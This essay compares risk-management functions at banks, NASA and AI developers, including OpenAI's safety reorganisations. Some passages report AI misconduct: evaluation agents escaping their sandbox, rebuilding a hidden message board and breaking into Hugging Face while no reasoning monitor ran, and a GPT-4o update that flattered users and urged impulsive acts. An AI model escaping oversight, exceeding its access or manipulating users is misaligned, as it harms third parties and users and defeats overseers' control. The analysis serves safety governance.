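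For *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. The risk managers competed with other experts for decision makers' attention. They gained it partly through personal contacts and partly through "toolmaking", which meant adopting and reworking reports, models and other tools to make them useful in decisions. On this account, a formal right to send the board a report does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

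The same would apply at an AI developer. A separate safety team might send the training team a forty-page assessment after that team has made its main choices. An embedded researcher could instead build a test that runs every night during training and alerts everyone when the model starts to deceive its users. The builders would come to rely on the test, and the researcher would influence hundreds of small decisions that never reach the board.

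But these field studies covered only a few banks, and they did not test whether the more influential risk managers prevented more losses. Risk managers can become popular by giving useful warnings or by holding back the ones their colleagues would rather not hear, and from the outside both look like a good working relationship.

### Proposals for a separate function at AI developers

Several researchers want AI developers to copy the separation found in older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power. It proposes that each risk have a named owner responsible for managing it. The board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function, shielded from peer pressure, would be able to challenge those decisions. In a related 2025 proposal, Ben Robinson and James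 Ginns called for a central risk function under a chief risk officer.

A central risk function also has an advantage in information. Several teams may each see part of a problem and treat it as minor. Someone whose job covers the whole company is more likely to put the parts together.

Campos and colleagues point out that much risk work doesn't need the finished model, which partly answers the usual complaint that separate units arrive late and slow everything down. A developer can decide how much risk it will tolerate, work out how a model might cause harm and set its thresholds before the final training run. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers have to wait. A separate unit that worked this way would have months to prepare, though it would still depend on the development team to share its plans.

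This case rests on analogy and reasoning, since nobody has compared AI developers with and without a central risk function. The analogy with banks is imperfect because qualified staff are harder to find in AI. A bank can hire a chief risk officer from another bank, along with staff who have measured loan losses for twenty years. Few people can judge whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, and many of those who can want to do research. If a developer moves them all into a review unit, it may lose the people who make its models safer.

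A developer can mix the two designs, for example by leaving most safety researchers with the training teams and keeping a small separate group with the right to see raw results and repeat important tests. The embedded researchers would find problems early, and the separate group would judge whether the fixes worked. This arrangement protects very little if the executive who runs the training teams can also cut the separate group's budget or decide which results it sees.

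### Earlier safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. Its Superalignment team, set up to find ways to control AI more capable than humans, broke up in May 2024 when both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of highly capable AI had left by August 2024.

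In October 2024 Miles Brundage left as well. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described his team as working on policies to help the company and society prepare for more advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team, called AGI Readiness, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, after sixteen months and made its leader "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026).

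People leave companies for many reasons, including better offers from rivals, so departures alone don't prove that a risk function is weak. But these teams do illustrate a difficulty with separation, because management could dissolve them even though they had their own names and leaders. A separate team without firm backing from the board may even be easier to remove than researchers whose work the training teams need every day.

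### The July 2026 merger

On July 10, 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had reorganised to bring its safety and research teams closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

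In the memo, Chen justified the change by saying that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened. This is an argument for keeping safety work close to development when time is short. If a new model arrives every few weeks, a separate unit that starts work when training ends will either delay each launch or check very little. Glaese, who took over the safety teams, also had a background in alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, rather than in sales.

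Critics read the same memo differently. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, stresses that Glaese in turn reports to Chen. If a safety lead wants two more weeks of testing and the head of a training project does not, the disagreement goes to an executive responsible for both safety and the pace of research. The guidelines for large American banks bar front line executives from overseeing a risk management unit. Schuett's plan for AI developers puts research in the first line, so the same rule would forbid this arrangement.

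The July change may have been smaller than it seemed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called it the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a strongly critical commentary, cites a report in *The Information* that safety answered to the chief research officer by the spring of 2026. If so, safety had no independent line to the top before the merger, which added a layer between Chen and the safety teams.

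### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

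An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (AI's ability to help build better AI). They all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web kept its original article below the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

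Both sides agree that the work continues and that different people lead it for different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "team", which can mean people who share a manager or people who work together on a single assessment.

The distinction matters when risks combine. Suppose a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving AI software. The cyber lead and the self-improvement lead might each find it below their own threshold. Together, the two abilities could let the model break into the computers that run its own training and change how its successor turns out. Constantin argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. Jain could still combine the leaders' assessments, since they all report to her office, but OpenAI did not say in its statement whether anyone below her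 level was responsible for doing so.

### Warnings that did not travel

An accident at OpenAI that July partly tested both designs. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of the trouble to information that stayed in one part of the company.

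In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed some of the routes the agents had used, and the evaluations resumed. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The agents rebuilt it within days and used it to share what they needed for the attack.

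Someone working close to the models noticed the problem six weeks early, as supporters of integration would predict. The company then failed to connect that observation with the outage, the kind of failure a central risk function is supposed to prevent. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version it later adopted would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A risk function with a view of the whole company might have asked why such important tests had no monitor.

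The missed warning came before Chen's memo, so the July merger can't explain it. OpenAI also made sacrifices afterwards. It paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. This shows that a research organisation with safety inside it can stop its own projects, at least after a public failure. Stopping because of a warning is harder, since the builders can still argue that nothing will go wrong.

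### Culture and the freedom to object

Several more people with safety or ethics roles left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists, besides Heidecke, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams. David Robinson, who had led work on the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October. He argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) recounts. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

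This is one person's view, though a well-informed one. It resembles the business model channel in the bank study, where a company's culture determined both how much risk it took and how much standing it gave its risk managers. If that is right about OpenAI, moving the safety teams elsewhere on the organisation chart would change little by itself, because the same leaders would choose who ran the teams and how seriously to take them.

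OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns and unsure what was allowed. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

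Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. But a risk function's independence depends partly on who can fire its members. At banks, the Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve the removal of the chief risk officer, the function's most senior member, and wants the bank to disclose the removal publicly. A chief executive can still remove a bad chief risk officer under this rule, but must first persuade the board that the reason isn't an unwelcome warning.

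## Evidence, measurement and the burden of proof

Even if a risk function's staff have secure jobs and can speak directly to the board, they still have to persuade it, and the revenue unit usually brings better numbers. Revenue and user figures arrive every day, but the harm that the risk staff fear may never have happened, so they can offer only an estimate of it.

Suppose a product team expects a new model to earn $10 million a week. It tells the board that a two-week delay will cost $20 million, and supports this with figures from the last launch. The safety team thinks there is a chance of between 0.1% and 5% that the model will contribute to an accident costing $1 billion, and that two more weeks of work would halve that chance. The delay would therefore save between $500,000 and $25 million on average. The product team's figure is less reliable than it looks, because some customers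 would wait for the model. But it is a single number drawn from company records, while the top of the safety team's range is fifty times the bottom.

### What a clean test can prove

More testing only slowly narrows the range of plausible failure rates. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault is rarer than that. At a million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations would occur about 100 times daily.

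Suppose a developer has run 1,000 tests for a fault and all were clean. If the product team must show that the fault is rarer than one in 10,000, the launch is delayed, because 1,000 tests can't show that. If the safety team must show that the fault is more common than that, the launch goes ahead, because the tests found no failures. The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for rare harms.

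Placing the burden of proof on the people who want to launch also has a drawback. No amount of testing can show that a risk is zero, so a company that insisted on certainty would never release anything. In *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, Stulz (2014) argues that overly rigid risk management can destroy value. A bank that aimed for the highest credit rating would usually have to give up too many profitable projects, and its staff would come to see risk managers as police rather than partners. Stulz is assessing value to shareholders, and accepts that the best level of risk for them may be too high for society. A workable rule therefore has to specify how much risk is tolerable and how confident the company must be that it has stayed below that level.

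### When a loss is a failure of risk management

Even a disaster may not settle who was right, because the same loss can follow from a good bet or a bad one. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) uses the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. A 99% chance of gaining 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70% would have given the fund an excellent average return of 24.05%. If its managers knew these odds and took the bet, the loss was bad luck. If the true chance of the loss was 25%, the average return was only 1.25%, and somebody had made a serious mistake.

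Stulz goes slightly too far in concluding that the loss alone is no evidence of whether the managers made this mistake. The loss is 25 times as likely under the worse odds, so someone who had thought there was a 1% chance of such a mistake should raise that to about 20%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to find the managers at fault. As Stulz says, an investigator has to look at what the managers knew when they made the decision and how they used it.

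Stulz lists six ways in which risk management can fail.

| Failure | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Measuring a known risk wrongly | Putting the chance of a large loss at 1% when it is 25% |
| Leaving a risk out | Union Bank of Switzerland let a profitable group of traders keep separate computers, outside its new risk system, and the group then lost heavily |
| Failing to tell top management | Reports on American mortgages at UBS, the bank's successor, were too complex, out of date or sent to the wrong people |
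| Failing to monitor a risk | A complex derivative becomes more dangerous during the day although nobody trades it |
| Failing to manage a risk | A bank has no plan for cutting its risk quickly in a crisis |
| Using the wrong measure | A bank checks how often it loses more than $100 million in a day, but not whether it could lose $10 billion |

A risk manager who measured a danger correctly and explained it clearly has not failed if the board and top management accept the risk and the company suffers a loss. By this standard, an AI developer's risk function would not be at fault, but its board might be, because it may have accepted the danger on behalf of people outside the company.

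### JPMorgan and the London Whale

A risk function with its own numerical measure of risk is harder to ignore, but the revenue unit can then try to change the measure. In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The trades came from the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of surplus deposits, and became known as the "London Whale" trades because of their size.

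The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the dispute over the bank's value at risk (VaR) from emails, recorded calls and interviews. VaR is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan's VaR was the loss it expected to exceed on about five of every hundred trading days. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank.

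On January 9, 2012, the office stood at $88 million and the bank at $123 million. Nobody told the traders to stop, and by January 16 their purchases had taken both over their limits. The breach lasted four days, and the bank notified its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the rest of its operating committee.

The traders could have sold some of their positions, but the office's managers were counting on a new VaR model that was awaiting approval. On January 20 Irvin Goldman, the office's CRO, wrote to John Hogan, the bank's CRO. Goldman said that staff were offsetting some positions every day, but that the most important remedy was the new model, which would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

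Dimon and others then approved a temporary exemption from the limit, according to DealBook's *Report Details Missteps in Trading at JPMorgan* (2013). The new model took effect on January 30. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study of the losses, notes that the model immediately appeared to halve the VaR. The traders used the room this created to add tens of billions of dollars in derivatives.

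Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, had built the model in about two months at the request of Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. Hagan had never designed a VaR model. The bank's Model Review Group had to approve it, and Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" among the reviewers. JPMorgan's internal inquiry found some evidence that this pressure hurried the group and may have made it more willing to overlook flaws. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) explained that one flaw, an error in a spreadsheet formula, lowered the VaR. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, which might have exposed the error. It withdrew the model in May.

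The traders had a case against the old model. Hagan pointed out that the bank should have lost more than its VaR on at least five days in a hundred, but had not done so once in the previous year. This suggests that the old model overstated the risk, but doesn't show that the new one was accurate. The office also had a strong interest in a lower risk estimate. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo had sent its head, Ina Drew, a plan to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Of that, $7 billion would come from changes to risk models and $2 billion from cutting positions.

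In early March the bank's central modelling team used a different measure, which put the portfolio's potential loss much higher, at $6.3 billion in a year. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the results looked like "garbage", and later explained that he meant they were unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who led the bank's model development, wrote to Drew, Hogan and others that the figure had doubled since January because the traders had added $33 billion of positions. Martin-Artajo disputed this. By the time Venkatakrishnan persuaded Drew that the figure was right, the traders had already made their disastrous purchases of late March.

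The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck, and one bad year can't prove a model right or a risk manager wrong. The office's use of two standards of proof is more telling. Its managers accepted a lower figure from a hurried model within weeks, but treated a higher figure as wrong until the people who produced it could defend it.

In Stulz's terms, the new model mismeasured a known risk. The bank's leaders could not blame poor reporting for their failure to act in January, because they had received the notices. They also did not knowingly accept a possible $6 billion loss, since the people closest to the trades didn't believe the estimate. The office's risk managers also failed to manage the risk. Weiland told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his job was to describe risks rather than challenge trades, and that enforcing the limits was up to Drew.

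### The night before Challenger

In 1986, NASA formally placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. Before each space shuttle launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three higher levels of managers reviewed the certificates. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew members, found that NASA had followed this procedure but that the decision to launch was still flawed.

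The danger came from the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. After a seal eroded on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that everyone knew about the problem and that it was in the review records for the flight. The commission found no mention of it there, and managers at the top two levels had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

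On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they telephoned NASA with their concerns and said they thought the launch should be delayed. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager on the call, thought the head of the shuttle program, one level up, should be told. His colleague Stanley Reinartz understood the engineers to be raising questions rather than recommending a delay, and decided not to pass the matter up.

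A second call began at about 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly, one of its engineers, recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that he argued for this because of an inspection he had done a year earlier. He had examined the boosters from the coldest launch until then and seen that a large amount of hot gas had blown past the seals.

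NASA had already delayed the launch five times. Its officials objected that the engineers couldn't prove the O-rings would fail, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Its manager at the launch site, Allan McDonald, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company then came back on the line, called the temperature data "inconclusive", and therefore recommended a launch, although its engineers still disagreed.

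Under the written procedure, inconclusive data about a vital seal should have kept the space shuttle Challenger on the ground. Managers cleared it to fly the evening before launch despite such data, because the burden of proof had moved to the people who objected. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, said forty years later, "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe." The engineers could show only that the risk had gone up, since nobody had flown the boosters in such cold.

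The shuttle's safety record made their position harder. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty if every flight carried a 12% chance of disaster. The record was also mostly irrelevant to the dispute, because those flights had taken place in warmer weather.

The commission treated the accident largely as a failure to inform the people with final authority, who it thought would very probably have stopped the launch had they known all the facts. That is plausible, but easy to believe in hindsight. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, instead place Challenger among the disasters in which decision-makers received a warning, discussed it and failed to act. Their account fits the managers on the call rather than the superiors the commission had in mind.

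### Discussion as a source of evidence

Kaplan and Mikes argue that a company can uncover risks without a reliable statistical model. In the disasters they studied, people usually had early warnings, but habit and overconfidence kept them from acting. Small departures from the plan that caused no harm came to seem normal. They therefore want risk managers to hold regular, intrusive discussions in which colleagues must explain how a project could go wrong.

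The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs unmanned space missions for NASA, changed how it managed risk after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999. It lost one because some calculations used imperial units and others metric. A model of known risks would have been unlikely to predict that mistake. The laboratory hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, who had each team list everything risky at the start of a project, write a plan for each item and track how the plan changed. Reviewers knew enough engineering to challenge the designers, and they made the final recommendation on whether to launch.

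At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, the CRO had no such authority. The CRO ran workshops in which employees ranked risks by likelihood, impact and how well the company could control them, and managers used the rankings to decide where to spend money. The company also used a five-point scale to set how much uncertainty it would tolerate for each goal. At the lowest point, managers always had to choose the safest option. An AI developer could use a similar scale to set the burden of proof for each kind of harm before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

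Kaplan and Mikes still see a use for numbers. In their example, Goldman Sachs stopped relying on VaR during the financial crisis, when losses exceeded it far too often, and turned to the daily market value of its mortgage holdings. Its risk managers knew when to stop trusting a model and had other figures to use instead.

Stulz raised the main objection in 2008, that without an established model, "subjective forecasts are easily questioned." If property experts expect house prices to hold, a board may question paying for an expensive study of a crash because a risk manager is worried. The dispute then becomes political, and its outcome depends on the company's culture and appetite for risk. AI developers are especially exposed to this problem because they have little data on past losses.

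Kaplan and Mikes quote this objection and accept that judgement will often dominate. But their examples come from organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management, so discussion had a good chance of working there. Lee believed the laboratory would never have given him the authority or resources he needed without the earlier failures. Kaplan and Mikes also concede that academic studies have yet to confirm whether risk management adds value. Their cases are good evidence that discussion can uncover hidden risks, but weaker evidence that it can stop a project whose leaders are impatient.

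### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. User data were favourable, but the company's own testers were uneasy. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

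OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the answers that score well. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

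Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the danger for some time.

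OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user data were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, even if it wins that approval through flattery. The testers' impressions were vague but valuable because they didn't depend on these ratings. In Stulz's terms, OpenAI used the wrong measures and left a risk out of its tests. The warning reached the people who made the decision, but they gave it too little weight.

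OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That an update can be withdrawn is a reasonable argument for requiring less proof before a launch than NASA should have required. The argument is strongest when harm appears quickly and can be undone. But OpenAI acknowledged that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old model could not help someone who had already acted on bad advice from the new one.

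OpenAI then changed its approval rules. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) had mainly tracked progress. The company now promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, publish the known limitations of even small updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

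On paper, this lightened the burden on the testers, who would no longer need a number to stop an update. But OpenAI did not say how serious or widespread their doubts had to be, or who would decide.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes an update's limitations, but they can't easily check whether it now listens to its testers. If OpenAI withheld an update because testers disliked it, the public would probably never find out, and testers may have had no doubts about an update that causes no trouble. David Robinson's complaint about rushed launches is some evidence that time pressure still limited care in 2026, but it concerns launches in general, so it doesn't show whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop one.

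## Rights to approve, stop and escalate in finance, spaceflight and aviation

A tester who is uneasy about a launch can stop it only if the tester, or someone who listens to them, has the power to do so. Companies give their risk staff powers ranging from a right to be consulted to a veto that nobody can overturn. The table lists seven of these powers, starting with the weakest, and applies each to the trading desk that wants to double its bond holding.

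| Power | What the risk manager can do | Who can override it | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give an opinion before the desk buys | The head of the desk, by ignoring it | Often none |
| Recorded objection | Put the disagreement in writing | The head of the desk, who can still buy | A dated warning with a name on it |
| Escalation | Take the dispute to a senior executive and finally to the board | The executive or the board | The referral and the answer |
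| Conditions | Approve the purchase only if the desk also cuts another risk | Anyone with the power to waive the condition | The condition, its deadline and any waiver |
| Co-signature | Withhold a signature that the purchase needs | An executive above both signatories, if the rules allow it | A missing signature, or an override in the executive's name |
| Stop until overruled | Halt buying that has already begun | A named senior person, who must order the restart | The stop order and the reasons for restarting |
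| Final veto | Refuse for good | Nobody, unless the company changes the rule or replaces the risk manager | The refusal and its reasons |

The order is only approximate, because escalation to a sympathetic board can achieve more than a condition that nobody enforces. What happens when the risk manager does nothing also matters. If the risk manager is on holiday, a desk that needs a co-signature has to wait, but one subject only to a right to stop can keep buying.

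### Formal and real authority

A formal veto can go unused for years. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer one explanation. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority can overrule a subordinate, but often won't if the subordinate knows much more.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody studies them. Some are so bad that picking at random is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures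 how closely their interests agree.

A superior who has studied the projects picks their own favourite. One who has not studied them accepts the subordinate's proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of the work, the superior can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If a superior studies 20% of decisions properly and a subordinate studies 90%, the superior's choice prevails 20% of the time and the subordinate's 72%, even though the superior has the right to reverse every decision. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act. A risk manager who can veto any of 200 trades a week but has time to examine only 20 is in a similar position. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent deadlines among the conditions that move real authority to the subordinate.

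But an unused veto may also be working well. In the trader model of Landier and colleagues, the trader expects a refusal and so proposes something better. Or the risk manager may fully understand the danger but be afraid to refuse, a possibility that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases, so it is more useful to know what evidence the risk manager sees and what happened the last few times they objected.

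### A veto over risky mortgages

The best direct evidence that a veto can reduce losses comes from home loans. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could approve most applications themselves. The riskier ones, 11% of the total, needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary. The risk manager read the documents, could question the loan officer but not the borrower, and made the final decision.

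A cut-off rule determined which applications the risk managers saw. The bank's software rated each one from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the loan with the home's value. Until April 2009, risk managers saw only loans for more than the home was worth, which were possible because a loan could also cover taxes and fees. From May 2009, they also saw loans for 90–100% of the home's value if the rating was between 6 and 8, and loans for 72–90% if the rating was 8.

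Applicants rated 5 and 6 differed little, but under the rule, after May 2009, only those rated 6 had to go through a risk manager to borrow 90–100% of the home's value. Among these larger loans, 4.36% of applicants rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6, even though the rating of 6 indicated slightly higher risk. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that the risk managers cut the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points.

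Berg also compared loans that the new rule covered with loans whose treatment stayed the same. The odds of default for the newly covered loans fell almost 60% more than for the others. The fall came suddenly in May 2009, so the economic recovery is an unlikely explanation. Loan officers could have altered an application to keep it away from the risk managers, but the bank had kept the figures they first entered. When Berg used those figures instead, the estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

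The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. In a talk on the study, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely defeated a candidate, but the other side behaved better because it expected an argument. The effect at the bank was about as large for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones, which is evidence against the idea that it came simply from the risk managers having more experience. But the study doesn't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expecting them.

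This bank kept all its mortgages, but other banks can sell their bad loans. *Enterprise Risk Management, Risk-Taking, and Macroeconomic Implications*, a study of American-style company-wide risk programmes, found that the programmes did not change the amount of mortgage lending but increased loan sales, especially of the loans most likely to default. A risk function may therefore protect its own bank by passing the risk to whoever buys the loans.

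### Credit Suisse and Archegos

A mortgage applicant has little bargaining power, and the bank can easily do without any single one. Credit Suisse was much more afraid of losing Archegos Capital Management as a client. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it could not pay its debts in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

Archegos mainly used swaps with Credit Suisse, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on certain shares and Archegos paid the bank for any losses. Archegos also had to deposit margin, money that would protect the bank if Archegos failed to pay. In 2019 Archegos argued that a rival charged less, and the bank cut the standard margin on its swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is based on an investigation of what followed by the law firm Paul, Weiss,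 which conducted more than 80 interviews for a committee of the bank's board.

Archegos exceeded two limits at the bank. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of cases. By August 2020 that estimate was almost $530 million. The second was a $250 million limit on the loss in a hypothetical market crash. On July 22, 2020, the estimated loss was $828 million.

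Staff distrusted the first measure because the bank had recently changed the calculation and the new method had produced errors. For the second, they used a milder crash scenario, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%, but Archegos was still over the limit. As in the London Whale case, it was easier to change the measure than to cut the position. In February 2021 the bank's credit risk staff, who were independent of the business, lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time raised its limits to $50 million and $500 million.

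On paper, credit risk staff at Credit Suisse had to approve any trade that took Archegos over its exposure limit. But the traders did not check the limit before trading and left credit risk to another team within their own business. On August 25, 2020, credit risk staff insisted that Archegos could not add to its bets on rising prices at the existing margins. Two weeks later the business renewed six such bets, worth $78 million, for two years at a margin of 7.5%. The bank's investigators found no evidence that credit risk staff had approved the renewals.

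The analyst who covered Archegos complained to a supervisor in September that the team inside the business had lost everyone the analyst would trust to "have a backbone". The team's new head had spent years in sales and marketing, with Archegos as a client, and was still Archegos's main contact. The supervisor agreed that the team wasn't managing the risk properly. Senior people also knew about the breaches of the crash limit. The investment bank's CRO had to sign off on any breach above $125 million, and the global chief credit officer on any above $1 billion.

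That September, after losing $214 million on another fund, the bank set up a committee to review risky clients, co-chaired by the investment bank's CRO. At the first meeting, the head of the team inside the business said the two sides had already agreed on how to deal with Archegos. The committee asked to hear about any changes at a future meeting but set no deadline, and one member later said it had no "teeth".

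The committee next discussed Archegos on March 8, 2021, when the swaps stood at about $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's. The business had proposed new terms that would have required about $1.3 billion of extra margin. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks on those terms had made no progress by the middle of the following week. The talks made no progress, but the bank never collected the money. Instead, between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos, with both risk teams' approval, $2.4 billion of margin that Archegos was entitled to request.

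Escalation stopped at this committee. Under its rules, a case went to the investment bank's chief executive only if the members could not agree, and they did agree. Such a rule is of little use when risk staff give way before there is open disagreement. The chief executive and the group CRO both recalled first hearing of Archegos on March 24, the evening it told the bank it could not pay. The board's papers had mentioned it once, on page 47 of an appendix.

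They gave way largely to keep the client. Archegos brought in $16 million of revenue in 2020, and the bank expected $40 million in 2021. Staff took comfort from the bank's right to demand more margin on three days' notice, but the business considered using it a "nuclear" option. When credit risk staff asked for $1 billion in February 2021, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and eventually settled for $500 million. Credit risk staff had made a similar argument in October, when they warned of "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The bank eventually lost more than 340 times its 2020 revenue from Archegos.

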